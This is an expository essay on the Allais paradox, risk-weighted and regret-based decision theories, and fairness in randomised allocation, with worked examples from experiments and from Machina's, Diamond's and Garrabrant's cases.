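Allais published a related example, now called the *common-ratio effect*. In Kahneman and Tversky's version, many people prefer a sure $3,000 to an 80% chance of $4,000, but prefer a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. The second choice divides each chance of winning in the first by four. This also divides the expected utilities by four (setting the utility of nothing at 0), so the preference should stay the same. Mongin reports that this version produces clearly higher rates of violation than the choices among A, B, C and D.

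However, people often choose differently when they face the same choice twice, and this randomness can produce the same pattern. Suppose a woman maximises expected utility but makes random errors when comparing options, and takes the sure $3,000 on 80% of occasions. Dividing the probabilities by four also divides the gap in expected utility by four, but her errors stay the same size. If the errors follow the common logistic form, she takes the 25% chance of $3,000 on only 59% of occasions. If her errors are also independent, she shows Allais's pattern 33% of the time (0.80 × 0.41) and the reverse pattern 12% of the time (0.20 × 0.59). An experimenter would see a strong common-ratio effect even though her underlying preferences satisfy the axiom.

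To get around this problem, McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks*, asked 900 people to state the prize that would make them indifferent between two options, once at the original probabilities and once at the reduced ones. Under expected utility, the two answers should agree apart from noise. They found no systematic preference in Allais's direction.

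Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026) dispute this conclusion in *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*. They object that adding an independent error to the value of every lottery produces an agent who violates independence at every moment. If the noise is in her utility function, so that she maximises expected utility with slightly different tastes each time, the ordinary comparison of choices is unbiased. They also show that, under assumptions that allow for independent errors, expected utility is compatible with a very wide range of average valuations. They propose counting a violation only when a majority prefers the sure prize and a majority prefers the riskier option at the reduced probabilities. The woman in the example above passes this test, because 80% and 59% are both more than half.

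An earlier survey of 143 experiments found evidence consistent with the common-ratio effect in 78% of them. Under the stricter test, the figure falls to 41%, with the reverse effect in 7%. In the choice data that McGranaghan and colleagues collected, the effect and its reverse each appear in 10% of cases. Echenique and Tserenjigmid attribute the gap partly to the prizes and probabilities used, since earlier experimenters had mostly chosen them from a narrow range.

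*Connecting Common Ratio and Common Consequence Preferences* (McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues, 2026) is the most systematic study outside that range. It tested 2,102 people on 20 combinations of probabilities. Both of Allais's effects appeared close to the classic numbers, but over much of the rest of the range the common-ratio effect was modest and the A-and-D pattern reversed. The reversal grew as the chance of the top prize fell relative to the chance of nothing, which agrees with what Blavatskyy and colleagues found in the older experiments. McGranaghan and colleagues estimate that about half the variation in valuations reflects real differences in preference and the rest is noise.

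### Whether people correct themselves

Savage decided on reflection that he had made a mistake, and changed his answers. If most people did the same, the choices would be weak evidence against independence as a standard of rationality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descriptive Decision Theory* (2017) reports that Slovic and Tversky gave Allais's problem to 29 people in 1974, and 17 chose A and D. Slovic and Tversky then gave each participant an argument against their position and asked them to choose again. Violating the axiom was still the most common response. The sample was small, and the prizes were imaginary.

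In *When Choices Are Mistakes* (Nielsen and Rehbeck, 2022), participants had a financial incentive to report which axioms they wanted their decisions to satisfy. They then chose between lotteries, and could revise if their choices conflicted with an axiom they had selected. Most participants (83%) selected the sure-thing principle, and three quarters of these people then violated it. When they saw the conflict, 34% of the violators changed their choices, 16% gave up the axiom, and the other half left the conflict unresolved.

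People may find an axiom more attractive in the abstract than in a particular choice. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) reports a modified version of this experiment with four axioms, including branch independence, a relative of the sure-thing principle. Endorsement ranged from about 40% to above 80%, depending on the axiom. In about a quarter of cases, participants violated an axiom in a way that could be clearly interpreted, and nearly 70% of these violations were intentional. That share covers all four axioms together, so it may differ for branch independence. It does suggest that many violators are not simply confused, but it does not show what they care about.

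### "Nothing, with regret"

Someone who chooses B and wins nothing knows she gave up a guaranteed fortune, and she may regret it bitterly. If she chooses D and wins nothing, she can tell herself that C would probably have paid nothing too. Some philosophers therefore treat winning nothing after choosing B and winning nothing after choosing D as different outcomes. Baccelli and Mongin set this out with an urn of 100 numbered balls (prizes in millions).

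| Option | Balls 1–10 | Ball 11 | Balls 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| B | 500 | 0, with regret | 100 |
| C | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| D | 500 | 0, without regret | 0 |

Suppose the chooser's utilities for 0, 100 and 500 million are 0, 10 and 13. Without regret, B has a higher expected utility than A (10.2 to 10), and D has a higher one than C (1.3 to 1.1), so she should take the riskier option both times. If regret at drawing ball 11 after choosing B lowers her utility by 30, B's expected utility drops to 9.9 and the other three don't change. She now prefers A and D while maximising expected utility. Any reduction of more than 20 would give the same preferences.

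The redescribed choices don't violate the sure-thing principle, but only because it no longer applies to them, since B and D now differ on ball 11 as well as on balls 12–100. Baccelli and Mongin also call the redescription incomplete. If one of balls 1–10 comes up, someone who chose A has missed 500 million, and she may regret that too. The label "without regret" is also a problem. If a single ball settles both options and ball 11 comes up, someone who chose D knows that C would have paid her 100 million, just as A would have paid someone who chose B.

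Baccelli and Mongin test the redescription by replacing the labels with worked-out theories of regret. An option's regret on a given ball is the best utility available on that ball minus the utility the option would give the agent. Under the *minimax-regret* rule, she picks the option whose largest regret is smallest.

| Option | Regret on balls 1–10 | Regret on ball 11 | Regret on balls 12–100 |
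|---|---|---|---|
| A, when B is the alternative | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| B, when A is the alternative | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| C, when D is the alternative | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| D, when C is the alternative | 0 | 10 | 0 |

She picks both A and C, so Allais's pattern does not appear. On balls 12–100, the two options in each choice pay the same, so she has nothing to regret whether both pay 100 million or both pay nothing. This is why her rule, like other regret rules that compare the options ball by ball, obeys the sure-thing principle.

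*Disappointment* instead comes from comparing what an option delivers with what it led the agent to expect. In a simplified version of a model by David Bell, a prize that falls short of the option's average payoff loses some utility, and the loss grows with the shortfall. The average payoffs are 139 million for B, 11 million for C and 50 million for D. Suppose the loss is one twentieth of the square root of the shortfall in millions. A's average utility over the 100 balls is then 10 and B's is 9.92, while C's is 0.95 and D's is 0.98, so the agent chooses A and D. Nearly all of B's loss comes from balls 12–100, where the agent wins 100 million after expecting 139 million. Baccelli and Mongin judge each option by its worst case rather than its average and say that this also yields A and D, but on their own figures C has a better worst case than D, because the agent expected only 11 million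 from it.

Bell's model produces the pattern by giving up the sure-thing principle for money. Lowering the shared prize on balls 12–100 from 100 million to nothing lowers the average from B's 139 million to D's 50 million, so the agent is less disappointed to get nothing on ball 11. The principle forbids the prize on some balls from affecting the value of the prize on another in this way. Baccelli and Mongin conclude that a worked-out theory can keep the principle or produce Allais's choices, but not both. A defender could reply that the principle should apply to money and disappointment together. Then "100 million as expected" and "100 million, 39 million less than expected" are different outcomes, and A and B no longer share anything on balls 12–100. This reply removes the contradiction, but it again means that the principle doesn't apply to the example.

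Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden's 1982 regret theory does produce the pattern. Baccelli and Mongin trace this to the assumption that each option has a separate draw. In a simple version, the agent squares each gap in utility between the options, so large gaps count disproportionately, and multiplies the result by the gap's probability. A gives 10 more units than B with probability 0.01, which counts as 1 in favor of A, and 3 fewer with probability 0.10, which counts as 0.9 in favor of B. The agent therefore picks A. Separate draws don't change this choice because A always pays the same.

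Her choice between C and D depends on whether one ball settles both options or each has its own draw. With one ball, the gaps are the same as for A and B, and she picks C. With separate draws, the probability that C pays while D does not is 0.11 × 0.90 = 0.099, which adds 0.099 × 10² = 9.9 in favor of C. The probability that D pays while C does not is 0.10 × 0.89 = 0.089, which adds 0.089 × 13² = 15.0 in favor of D, so she picks D. The claim that someone who wins nothing with D would probably have won nothing with C is true when the draws are separate. But her preference then depends on how the results of the two options are linked, which a list of prizes and probabilities for each option does not show.

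### Changing the rule and keeping the money

The alternative is to leave the outcomes as sums of money and accept that the agent violates independence. Allais himself proposed adding to expected utility a term for how spread out and how lopsided a lottery's utilities are. The philosopher Lara Buchak defends a different rule, *risk-weighted expected utility*, as rationally permissible. List an option's outcomes from worst to best as x₁, …, xₙ, with probabilities p₁, …, pₙ. Its value is

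REU = u(x₁) + r(p₂ + … + pₙ)[u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + … + r(pₙ)[u(xₙ) − u(xₙ₋₁)].

The agent counts the worst outcome in full, then adds each improvement on it, weighted by a function r of her chance of doing at least that well. This risk function never decreases, and r(0) = 0 and r(1) = 1. If r(p) = p, the formula reduces to expected utility. If r is convex, it lies below p and gets steeper as p rises, so the agent gives less weight to improvements she is unlikely to get.

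Take the utilities 0, 10 and 13 again, and let r(p) = p²:

- A: 10
- B: 0.99² × 10 + 0.10² × 3 = 9.801 + 0.030 = 9.831
- C: 0.11² × 10 = 0.121
- D: 0.10² × 13 = 0.130

She prefers A to B and D to C. In both comparisons, the extra chance of 500 million adds 0.03 to the value of the riskier option. Giving up one chance in a hundred of winning anything lowers its value by 0.199 when her chance falls from certainty to 99%, but by only 0.021 when it falls from 11% to 10%. The formula quantifies Allais's idea that an added chance of nothing matters more when it is the only chance of nothing.

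Risk-weighted theory belongs to the *rank-dependent* family, in which an event's weight depends partly on how its outcome ranks among the option's other outcomes. Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory, which describes how people actually choose, is related. Buchak's theory keeps the sure-thing principle only in a restricted form, for options that rank the events in the same order. C pays less on balls 12–100 than on ball 11, while B pays more, so the restricted principle does not apply to Allais's choices.

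The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the motivation for Buchak's theory with two coffee drinkers who both prefer one cup for sure to a coin toss between none and two. One cannot tolerate a second cup. The other would enjoy it as much as the first, but would risk a guaranteed minimum only for a chance at something very valuable. Expected utility theory can represent both drinkers' preferences only with a utility function that levels off, whereas Buchak's theory can represent the second drinker's with a straight utility function and a convex risk function. The economist Matthew Rabin showed that the levelling-off explanation also has strange consequences. An expected utility maximiser who, at every level of wealth, would turn down an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110 must also turn down an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any sum, however large.

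Critics reply that agents who follow such rules may refuse free information or abandon their plans partway through a sequence of choices. The experiments also make it harder to use the theory to describe people. With a convex risk function, the last step up to certainty always weighs at least as much as an equal step lower down, so the agent can never choose both B and C. With a concave function, she can never choose both A and D. Describing someone who shows Allais's pattern at his probabilities and the reverse at an even split therefore requires a risk function that is neither convex nor concave.

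### Telling regret from a violation

Regret and risk weighting can lead to the same choices among A, B, C and D. To tell them apart, an experimenter has to hide the chooser's own result as well as what the other option would have paid, because she could compare her result with A's known payment. One way is to send the prize to a charity she values and never tell her what it received. If she still chooses A and D, the pain of finding out cannot be the reason. She might feel uneasy about having taken the 1% risk, but if she will never learn the result, that unease is hard to distinguish from simply disliking the risk.

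Another test uses one ball for both options and makes this obvious to the chooser. Loomes and Sugden's kind of regret should then stop producing the pattern, while disappointment and risk weighting should not be affected. Conlisk's staged version, in which the pattern nearly vanished, comes close to this test if participants imagined a single first draw for both options. But the stages also made the problem easier, so his result does not show that regret caused the pattern. A conference abstract, *The Effect of Framing on when Choices are Mistakes*, describes an experiment that varies how clearly participants can see which results of the options occur together, and then checks whether those who violate an axiom want to correct their choices.

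A chooser might also care about what she turned down even if she never feels anything about it. In Bradley and Stefánsson's 2017 theory, for example, getting nothing can be worse if she would have been guaranteed something had she chosen differently. The table shows what each explanation predicts for the A-and-D pattern.

| Reason for choosing A and D | Chooser never learns the result | One ball settles both options |
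|---|---|---|
| Regret about what the other option paid | Disappears | Disappears |
| Disappointment with her own option | Disappears | Remains |
| Having turned down a guarantee, whether or not she feels it | Remains | Remains |
| More weight on worse outcomes | Remains | Remains |

An experimenter could separate the last two explanations by removing the guarantee and offering a choice between B and a 99.5% chance of 100 million (E). With the same utilities as before and r(p) = p², E is worth 9.90 and B 9.83 to a risk-weighted agent, so she takes E. An agent who minds only turning down a guarantee isn't offered one here, so she compares expected utilities of 10.2 for B and 9.95 for E, and takes B. If she also minds turning down a near-guarantee, she may take E, and the experimenter could not tell from this choice which of the two explanations is right.

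## A parent with one treat and two children

Unlike the person choosing among Allais's four options, who cares about her own winnings, the mother in another well-known case wins nothing herself. She has one treat that she cannot divide and two children, Abby and Ben. She is indifferent between giving it to Abby and giving it to Ben, but she would rather toss a coin than do either. The example comes from the economist Mark Machina's *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty* (1989), and it closely resembles one about a government that another economist, Peter Diamond, described in 1967.

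Diamond was objecting to John Harsanyi's 1955 argument that social welfare must be a weighted sum of individual utilities if individuals and society all satisfy the expected utility axioms and society is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every individual is. Epstein and Segal (1992) retell Diamond's example in *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions*. A government has one indivisible unit of a good to allocate in a society of two identical people. It can give the good to one of them or hold a draw with equal chances. Either way, one person gets the good and the other gets nothing. Many people still think the draw is better, because it gives both a fair chance.

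### Why independence rules out the toss

If the only outcomes are "Abby gets the treat" and "Ben gets the treat", the toss is a mixture of the two sure gifts. The mother prefers the toss to giving the treat to Abby, which we can write as

½Ben + ½Abby ≻ ½Abby + ½Abby.

The parent prefers tossing a coin to simply giving Abby the treat. Both options include a half chance that Abby gets it, and independence lets us remove that shared chance, so the parent must prefer giving the treat to Ben over giving it to Abby. But she also prefers the toss to simply giving Ben the treat, so by the same step she must prefer giving it to Abby over giving it to Ben, which is a contradiction. In *Counterfactual Desirability*, Bradley and Stefánsson (2015) describe the problem in terms of utilities, where the average of two numbers would have to be greater than both.

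The derivation does not require the mother to be indifferent between the children, which is useful because exact indifference is hard to establish from someone's choices. A mother who slightly favours Ben also violates the axiom if she would still rather toss. If Abby's getting the treat has a utility of 10 and Ben's getting it has a utility of 10.1, the toss has an expected utility of 10.05, so she would give the treat to Ben if she maximised expected utility.

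Besides independence, her preference for tossing a coin can violate stochastic dominance, which even Allais required of a rational person. Suppose the treat is an ice cream that melts a little while she looks for a coin. She considers either child getting the smaller ice cream worse than either child getting a whole one. If she still tosses the coin, she has chosen an option that is worse however it lands. Bradley and Stefánsson build a similar example in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, with three people and a small cost for using the coin.

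Risk weighting cannot explain the parent's preference for a coin toss either. When both outcomes are equally good, Buchak's formula has no improvements to weight, so the toss is worth as much as a sure gift, whatever the risk function. Bradley and Stefánsson consider this a limitation of Buchak's theory, because they think Allais's and Diamond's preferences both come from a concern for what could have happened but didn't.

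### Fairness outside the outcome, or inside it

Someone who keeps the material description and still wants to defend the mother has to replace independence with something else. Epstein and Segal keep expected utility for the individuals and drop it for society. They propose two other axioms:

- Mixture symmetry: if society is indifferent between two lotteries, a draw that favours one of them by 2 to 1 is as good as a draw that favours the other by 2 to 1, and likewise for any other odds.
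- Randomisation preference: if society is indifferent between two lotteries, but some people prefer one and some the other, an even chance of the two is strictly better than either.

These axioms, together with continuity and a requirement to respect unanimous preferences, hold exactly when social welfare is a quadratic function of the individuals' expected utilities that increases with each of them and favours balance between them. A simple example is the product of the two expected utilities. If the treat is worth 1 to a child and going without is worth 0, giving it to one child for certain scores 1 × 0 = 0, and tossing a coin for it scores ½ × ½ = ¼.

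Selden's agent used the same formula for wine and milk, where preferring a toss that never delivers both drinks looked strange. The same pattern looks decent when it involves children. The difference seems to be that each child, unlike a drink, has a claim to a chance.

Alternatively, the modeller can count "Abby gets the treat after a fair toss" and "Abby gets the treat because her mother picked her" as different outcomes, and do the same for Ben. If each outcome of a fair toss has a utility of 12 and each sure gift has a utility of 10, the toss has an expected utility of 12, so the mother maximises expected utility by tossing. The philosopher John Broome defends this kind of description by arguing that unfairness is a real feature of what happens. If Ben goes without and never had a chance, a description that mentions only the treat leaves out part of the outcome.

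Stefánsson and Bradley (2015), in *How Valuable are Chances?*, give an example in which someone cares more about fairness than about the prize. Bob's father has a spare watch and announces that he will give it to Bob's sibling. Bob doesn't particularly want the watch, but he is outraged. His father tosses a coin for it instead, and Bob is satisfied. Bob cannot value his chance as a means of getting a watch he does not want. Stefánsson and Bradley argue that he doesn't value it as a means to fair treatment either, because having the chance is part of being treated fairly.

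They also think Broome's strategy can save only the form of the principle that the chance of something should no longer matter once we know whether it happened. Calling one of Bob's outcomes "fair" makes his attitude formally consistent with this principle, but the outcome is fair only because he had a chance, so the chance still matters. They would rather list chances explicitly as part of an outcome.

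How the mother values a biased coin toss depends on what she means by "fair". The table compares three ways of valuing a toss between Abby and Ben. In the last column, she counts anything except an even toss as picking a child.

| Abby's chance | Sum of the children's expected utilities | Product of the children's expected utilities | Expected utility with outcomes marked "fair" or "picked" |
|---|---|---|---|
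| 1 | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.09 | 10 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 0.24 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 12 |

A mother who thinks a 60–40 toss is almost as good as an even one fits the product but not the two labels. The modeller can keep the redescription by grading fairness, giving every outcome of a toss a utility of p(1 − p), where p is Abby's chance. The expected utilities then match the products, but only because this kind of relabelling can fit any ranking of lotteries. With only two labels, the redescription makes a prediction about biased coins that could be wrong.

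Schwarz, in *Baccelli and Mongin (and others) on redescribing the outcomes*, lists Machina's mother among the alleged counterexamples to expected utility theory and regards the dispute as largely verbal. Economists want a utility function over material goods that predicts behaviour, and her choices conflict with such a function. Philosophers usually want a utility function that represents everything the agent ultimately cares about, so they consider a description of her options incomplete if it omits fairness.

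### The loser asks for another toss

*When Fair Isn't Fair* (Andreoni, Aydin and colleagues, 2018) retells Machina's story, in which Abby wins the coin toss. Ben pouts, then points out that his mother said she would rather toss a coin than give the treat to Abby, so she should toss again. She tells him "sorry kid, you had your chance" and refuses.

Ben is relying on what decision theorists call *consequentialism* (not the moral theory of the same name), the principle that a choice should depend only on what can still happen. Under the material description, what can still happen after the first toss is exactly what could happen before it. A mother who accepts the principle and strictly prefers tossing must therefore keep tossing, and neither child ever gets the treat. This problem doesn't arise if her preferences satisfy independence, because she is then indifferent to whether she tosses at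 all.

Machina rejects the principle, arguing that Ben's mother may take into account that he ran a risk and lost, even though the risk is over. *Betweenness Satisfying Preferences* (1990), one of the papers that took up this point, quotes his complaint that consequentialism is essentially independence applied over time, so it cannot be used as a neutral premise against people who reject independence. Peter Hammond and others had used it this way. Theorists call agents like this mother *resolute*, Edward McClennen's term. She is also *dynamically consistent*, meaning she carries out the plan she preferred at the start.

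Under the redescription, she can refuse Ben a second toss without rejecting consequentialism. If she hands over the treat now, the outcome is "Abby gets it after a fair toss". A second toss would produce a different outcome. Bradley and Stefánsson point out that it would give Ben, who lost the first toss, an overall chance of 3/4, since he had a 1/2 chance on the first toss and the second adds half of the remaining 1/2. Abby's overall chance would be only 1/4.

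This calculation assumes that Ben would have kept the treat if he had won the first toss. If his mother would have granted a second toss to whichever child lost, each child's overall chance would still be 1/2, and she would need a different reason for refusing. Bradley and Stefánsson mention one possible reason, that the treat belongs to Abby once she has won the toss.

So the refusal fits both descriptions. Under the material one, the first toss is a past event that the mother takes into account, and under the redescription it is part of what Abby gets. Bradley and Stefánsson add that a modeller who includes the chances in the outcomes to explain the refusal must use the same outcomes for the original choice, and then the preference for tossing no longer violates dominance. It would be unfair to the mother to use coarse outcomes when accusing her of a violation and fine ones when explaining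 her refusal. The refusal does rule out that she wants even chances from now on and ignores the first toss.

A mother who wants the toss to be fair should also avoid looking at the coin before she decides which child gets heads. If she already knows that it shows heads, she is simply picking a child. So she has a reason to turn down free information, which critics of non-expected-utility theories usually treat as a sign of irrationality. Bradley and Stefánsson reply that the criticism begs the question, because here the information would defeat the purpose of the toss.

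### Judging by the process and judging by the result

Ben accepted the toss and complained only when he lost. *Process Fairness and Dynamic Consistency* (Trautmann and Wakker, 2010) studies this change of view with a simple game. A random device proposes how to share a pie between a responder and a passive player. If the responder accepts, each player gets the proposed share, and if she rejects, both get nothing. Suppose the device is equally likely to offer her the whole pie or none of it.

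In many models of *outcome fairness*, a person values her own share but loses utility when the shares are unequal. Let her utility be her share minus 0.4 times the gap between the shares. If she is offered nothing, accepting gives her a utility of 0 − 0.4 = −0.4 and rejecting gives her 0, so she rejects.

Models of process fairness, including those of Bolton, Brandts and Ockenfels, of Krawczyk, and of Trautmann, are based on expected shares instead. If she plans to accept either proposal, each player expects half the pie, and the plan is worth 0.5. If she plans to accept only when the whole pie is hers, she still expects half but the other player expects nothing, and the plan is worth 0.5 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.3. She therefore plans to accept both. If she loses the draw and still counts the 50% chance she had of winning, she accepts the loss too.

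Trautmann and Wakker think the most plausible pattern is a mixture of these two. People judge the process before the draw, when they can see the whole range of possibilities, and judge the actual result afterwards. Someone who changes her view in this way is dynamically inconsistent, and will reject a result she had planned to accept. A contract or an organisation can hold people to the original plan, and a resolute person can hold herself to it. Trautmann and Wakker wrote that parents of two or more children would recognise the problem, but that as of 2010 no experiment had tested for it directly.

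### An experiment with lottery tickets

Andreoni and colleagues looked for it with 702 participants in San Diego. In each task, a computer had already allocated ten of 20 lottery tickets between two poor families in Kenya, and the participant allocated the other ten. The family with the winning ticket received a $10 donation. Participants saw photographs of a group of similar families but did not know which were family A and family B, so they had no reason to favour either.

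The design separates a concern for fair chances from a concern for final shares. One family always ends up with $10 and the other with nothing, so no allocation can make the final shares more equal. Earlier experiments were often harder to interpret. In one two-player game, people sometimes revised their decisions after a random draw, but their own money was at stake, so they may have acted out of self-interest.

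Some participants allocated their tickets before the draw, and others after learning that the winning ticket was one of their own ten, but not which one. Comparing the two groups' choices tests independence, for example when the computer has given all ten of its tickets to family A.

| Participant's ten tickets | A's chance before the draw | A's chance if the winning ticket is one of the participant's |
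|---|---|---|
| All to B | 50% | 0% |
| Five each | 75% | 50% |

Before the draw, every option gives A the prize with probability 1/2 and otherwise awards it according to the participant's tickets. Once she learns that the winning ticket is one of hers, the half that all the options share no longer applies. If she cares only about who wins and prefers "all to B" before the draw, she should still prefer it afterwards. Most choices made before the draw evened out the families' overall chances, as "all to B" does here. Among participants who chose after the draw, such choices were 34 percentage points less common. Giving each family five tickets was 35 points more common and was their most frequent choice.

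Other tasks were more like Ben's request. Participants allocated their tickets before the draw, and if the winning ticket was one of theirs, they got an unexpected chance to change the allocation. In one group they changed 68% of allocations, mostly to five each. Across all four groups in the main experiment, participants evened out the overall chances and then switched to five each in 44% of cases. In 17% they evened out the overall chances and kept that allocation, as Machina's mother would. In the table's example, switching raises A's overall chance to 75%, the same chance a second toss would give Ben.

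These preferences were often strong. In another version, the experimenters offered to add real money to the prize if the participant moved all her tickets to the family she had favoured less. Someone who cares equally about the families, and only about what they receive, should accept any increase. Participants turned down an extra 10 cents in 75% of cases and an extra $5 in 47%, although $5 would have increased the donation by half.

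The switches may be lapses that people would prevent if they could. To test this, Andreoni and colleagues let 72 participants decide in advance whether to keep the option of revising. They gave it up in 41% of cases, kept it in 30% and were indifferent in the rest. But participants who had never revised in earlier rounds, and so had no switches to prevent, gave it up more than 65% of the time. Those who had twice switched from even overall chances to five each gave it up only 17% of the time and kept it more than half the time. The experimenters suspect that many people gave up the option just to avoid entering the same answer twice.

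Many participants also planned the switch when they had to give all their instructions before the draw. Andreoni and colleagues conclude that these people were mostly consistent. The participants seem to think that every act should be even-handed when they perform it, whatever the overall chances turn out to be. They could also make the same choices because they don't want to be responsible for deciding who wins, and the experiment does not distinguish the two explanations.

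The label "after a fair toss" suits Machina's mother, for whom one fair toss settles the matter, but not the participants who switched, since an earlier fair draw evidently did not settle it for them. Redescribing their choices would require an outcome such as "the last decision was even-handed". Both kinds of people prefer tossing a coin to picking a child, so an observer can tell which idea of fairness they hold only from how they respond when the loser complains.

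### A kidney for one of two patients

Hospitals can face the mother's problem with much more at stake. In an example from Bradley and Stefánsson, a hospital has one kidney and two patients, Ann and Bob, who need it equally and have equal rights to treatment. Ann receives it and Bob dies. Bradley and Stefánsson expect most people to find this less bad if they learn that the hospital held a fair lottery.

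If the outcomes are "Ann lives and Bob dies" and the reverse, the case has the same structure as the treat, and by independence the lottery is no better than choosing Ann. The redescription distinguishes "Bob dies, having had a chance" from "Bob dies, never having had one". Bob had a chance if he would have lived had the draw gone the other way, whether or not he felt better about the result. In Allais's case, regret and disappointment are feelings a chooser can have after the draw, but the value of Bob's chance doesn't seem to depend on his being alive to appreciate it.

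The hospital's choice becomes harder when one patient would benefit much more. Suppose we can compare the patients' gains, and the kidney is worth 1 to Ann and 0.1 to Bob. A hospital that adds up expected gains gives it to Ann for certain. A hospital that multiplies them still tosses a fair coin, because the product 1p × 0.1(1 − p) is greatest when Ann's chance p is 1/2, however little Bob would gain. Other quadratic functions can give less extreme results. If welfare is the sum of the expected gains minus half the square of the difference between them, the best lottery gives Ann a chance of about 83%. Harsanyi objected in 1975 that giving artificial lotteries a moral role leads to very counterintuitive policies, and a fair coin here would be a good example. The objection has less force against the weighted lottery, and none against tossing a coin when the claims are equal.

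The kidney case also suggests a way to tell the two readings apart without another choice. Once Bob has died, nobody can change anything for him, but the hospital's director can still prefer one account of what happened to another. If who lives is the whole outcome, "Ann was picked" and "Ann won a fair draw" are the same outcome, and the director has no reason to hope for one over the other. If she is relieved to learn that there was a draw, fairness seems to be part of the outcome for her. She might answer that she only approves of the hospital's policy. We could then ask her about a hospital with no such policy, where a mislaid file happened to give each patient an even chance.

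## A couple deciding where to live

The mathematician Scott Garrabrant describes a married couple, Alice and Bob, choosing a city to settle in permanently. Alice prefers Atlanta and Bob prefers Boston. Bob's preference is stronger, so if these were the only options they would move to Boston. But Bob may get a job in California. He would much rather live there than in either city, and Alice likes it about as much as Boston. They think he has an 80% chance of an offer and agree to go if he gets it. If he doesn't, they plan to move to Atlanta, because Bob will already have had a very good chance of getting what he most wanted.

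If the outcomes are the three cities, this plan violates independence. The couple could have made Boston their fallback and kept the same 80% chance of California, so since they prefer Boston to Atlanta, they should prefer the plan with Boston. Their choice even violates stochastic dominance, because by their own ranking a Boston fallback would leave them no worse off if Bob gets the job and better off if he doesn't. Neither Allais's view nor Buchak's can justify the plan, since both rule out dominated options.

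### Multiplying expected utilities

Garrabrant thinks the plan is reasonable. He proposes a rule that produces it as part of a theory he calls *geometric rationality*, which *unpacking geometric rationality* (2025) rebuilds from smaller pieces for readers who found his own essays hard to follow. The rule starts from several utility functions, none of them ever negative, with weights w₁, …, wₙ that add up to 1. Here each function belongs to a person. The value of a lottery L is

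G(L) = EU₁(L)^w₁ × … × EUₙ(L)^wₙ.

Each person's expected utility is an ordinary average over possible outcomes, and the rule uses the geometric mean only to combine these expected utilities across people. For two people with equal weights, G is the square root of the product of their expected utilities, so it ranks lotteries the same way the product does.

Suppose the utilities of Atlanta, Boston and California are 1, 0.5 and 0.5 for Alice, and 0.1, 0.3 and 1 for Bob.

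| Option | Alice's expected utility | Bob's expected utility | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 1 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| Boston | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.15 |
| California if possible, otherwise Atlanta | 0.6 | 0.82 | 0.492 |
| California if possible, otherwise Boston | 0.5 | 0.86 | 0.43 |

When California is not an option, moving to Atlanta instead of Boston doubles Alice's utility but cuts Bob's to a third, so the product of their utilities falls. As a fallback, Atlanta raises Alice's expected utility by a fifth and lowers Bob's by less than a twentieth, so the product of their expected utilities rises. If q is Bob's chance of a job offer, this product is higher with Atlanta as the fallback than with Boston by −0.05 + 0.5q − 0.45q², which is positive for any q between 1/9 (about 11%) and 1. The couple should therefore choose Atlanta as their fallback whenever q is in that range.

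Like Machina's mother, they may also want to randomise. If California isn't an option, a 25% chance of Atlanta and a 75% chance of Boston scores 0.625 × 0.25, or about 0.156, which is higher than the score for the certainty of either city.

The rule requires a zero point for each person's utility, which the expected utility axioms don't determine. Adding 0.5 to all of Bob's utilities doesn't change his preferences, but Atlanta then scores 1 × 0.6 = 0.6 and Boston 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, so the couple would choose Atlanta from the start. In John Nash's theory of bargaining, which also maximises a product, each person's zero is the utility they would get if the two failed to agree.

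### One agent or two

Neither Alice nor Bob violates independence. Alice prefers Atlanta to Boston whether the cities are offered outright or as a fallback, and Bob prefers Boston in both cases. Only their joint choice reverses, so the couple violates the axiom only if they count as a single agent, as with the flatmates who take turns to shop.

Harsanyi's theorem, which Diamond attacked with his example of the indivisible good, shows how much a group gives up by satisfying the axioms. If the group and its members all satisfy them, and the group is indifferent between two lotteries whenever all its members are, then the group's utility must be a weighted sum of its members' utilities, plus a constant. The indifference condition means that the group's ranking depends only on the members' expected utilities, so each of the couple's options can be described by a pair of numbers, such as 0.6 and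 0.82. Because the group satisfies the axioms, its value for a mixture is the average of its values for the parts. Any function of such pairs that always averages in this way is a weighted sum plus a constant.

Let Alice's weight be a and Bob's b. The couple prefers Boston to Atlanta only if Bob's loss from moving to Atlanta outweighs Alice's gain, which means 0.2b > 0.5a. For the plans, the condition is 0.04b > 0.1a. Both conditions mean that Bob's weight is more than 2.5 times Alice's, so no choice of weights can make the couple prefer Boston in one case and Atlanta in the other.

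The theorem shows that this kind of fairness cannot come from adding up utilities. It doesn't show that the couple is irrational, because someone who defends their plan will deny that a group has to satisfy the axioms. One could object that the couple has no preferences, only a procedure for settling disagreements between two people who do. Garrabrant responds by asking why Bob should then count as having preferences, since an individual also has conflicting desires and may want to be fair to each of them.

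Alice and Bob might also avoid the problem if one could compensate the other. Garrabrant agrees that if they could transfer utility at a fixed rate, they should maximise the sum of their utilities at that rate and have the winner compensate the loser. He chose a large decision for the example so that compensation would not obviously be possible.

### An offer to switch

Suppose Bob doesn't get the job, and someone then offers to let the couple move to Boston instead of Atlanta for a penny. A couple who reapply the geometric rule to the remaining cities will accept, because Boston scores 0.15 and Atlanta 0.10. Garrabrant's couple refuse, because they still count Bob's lost chance of California in his favour.

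Their refusal could mean that they are a single agent who judges plans as wholes, including the parts that didn't happen. Or they could be two people who made a deal, in which case Bob still wants Boston and only his promise to Alice stops him. We could ask him privately what he would do if she released him from it.

Another way to rule out the promise is Garrabrant's variation, in which the couple accept the job without ever having discussed Atlanta or Boston. The money for the job disappears overnight, and the employer withdraws the offer. If they then choose Atlanta because they would have planned on it had they thought ahead, Bob is not keeping a promise, since he never made one.

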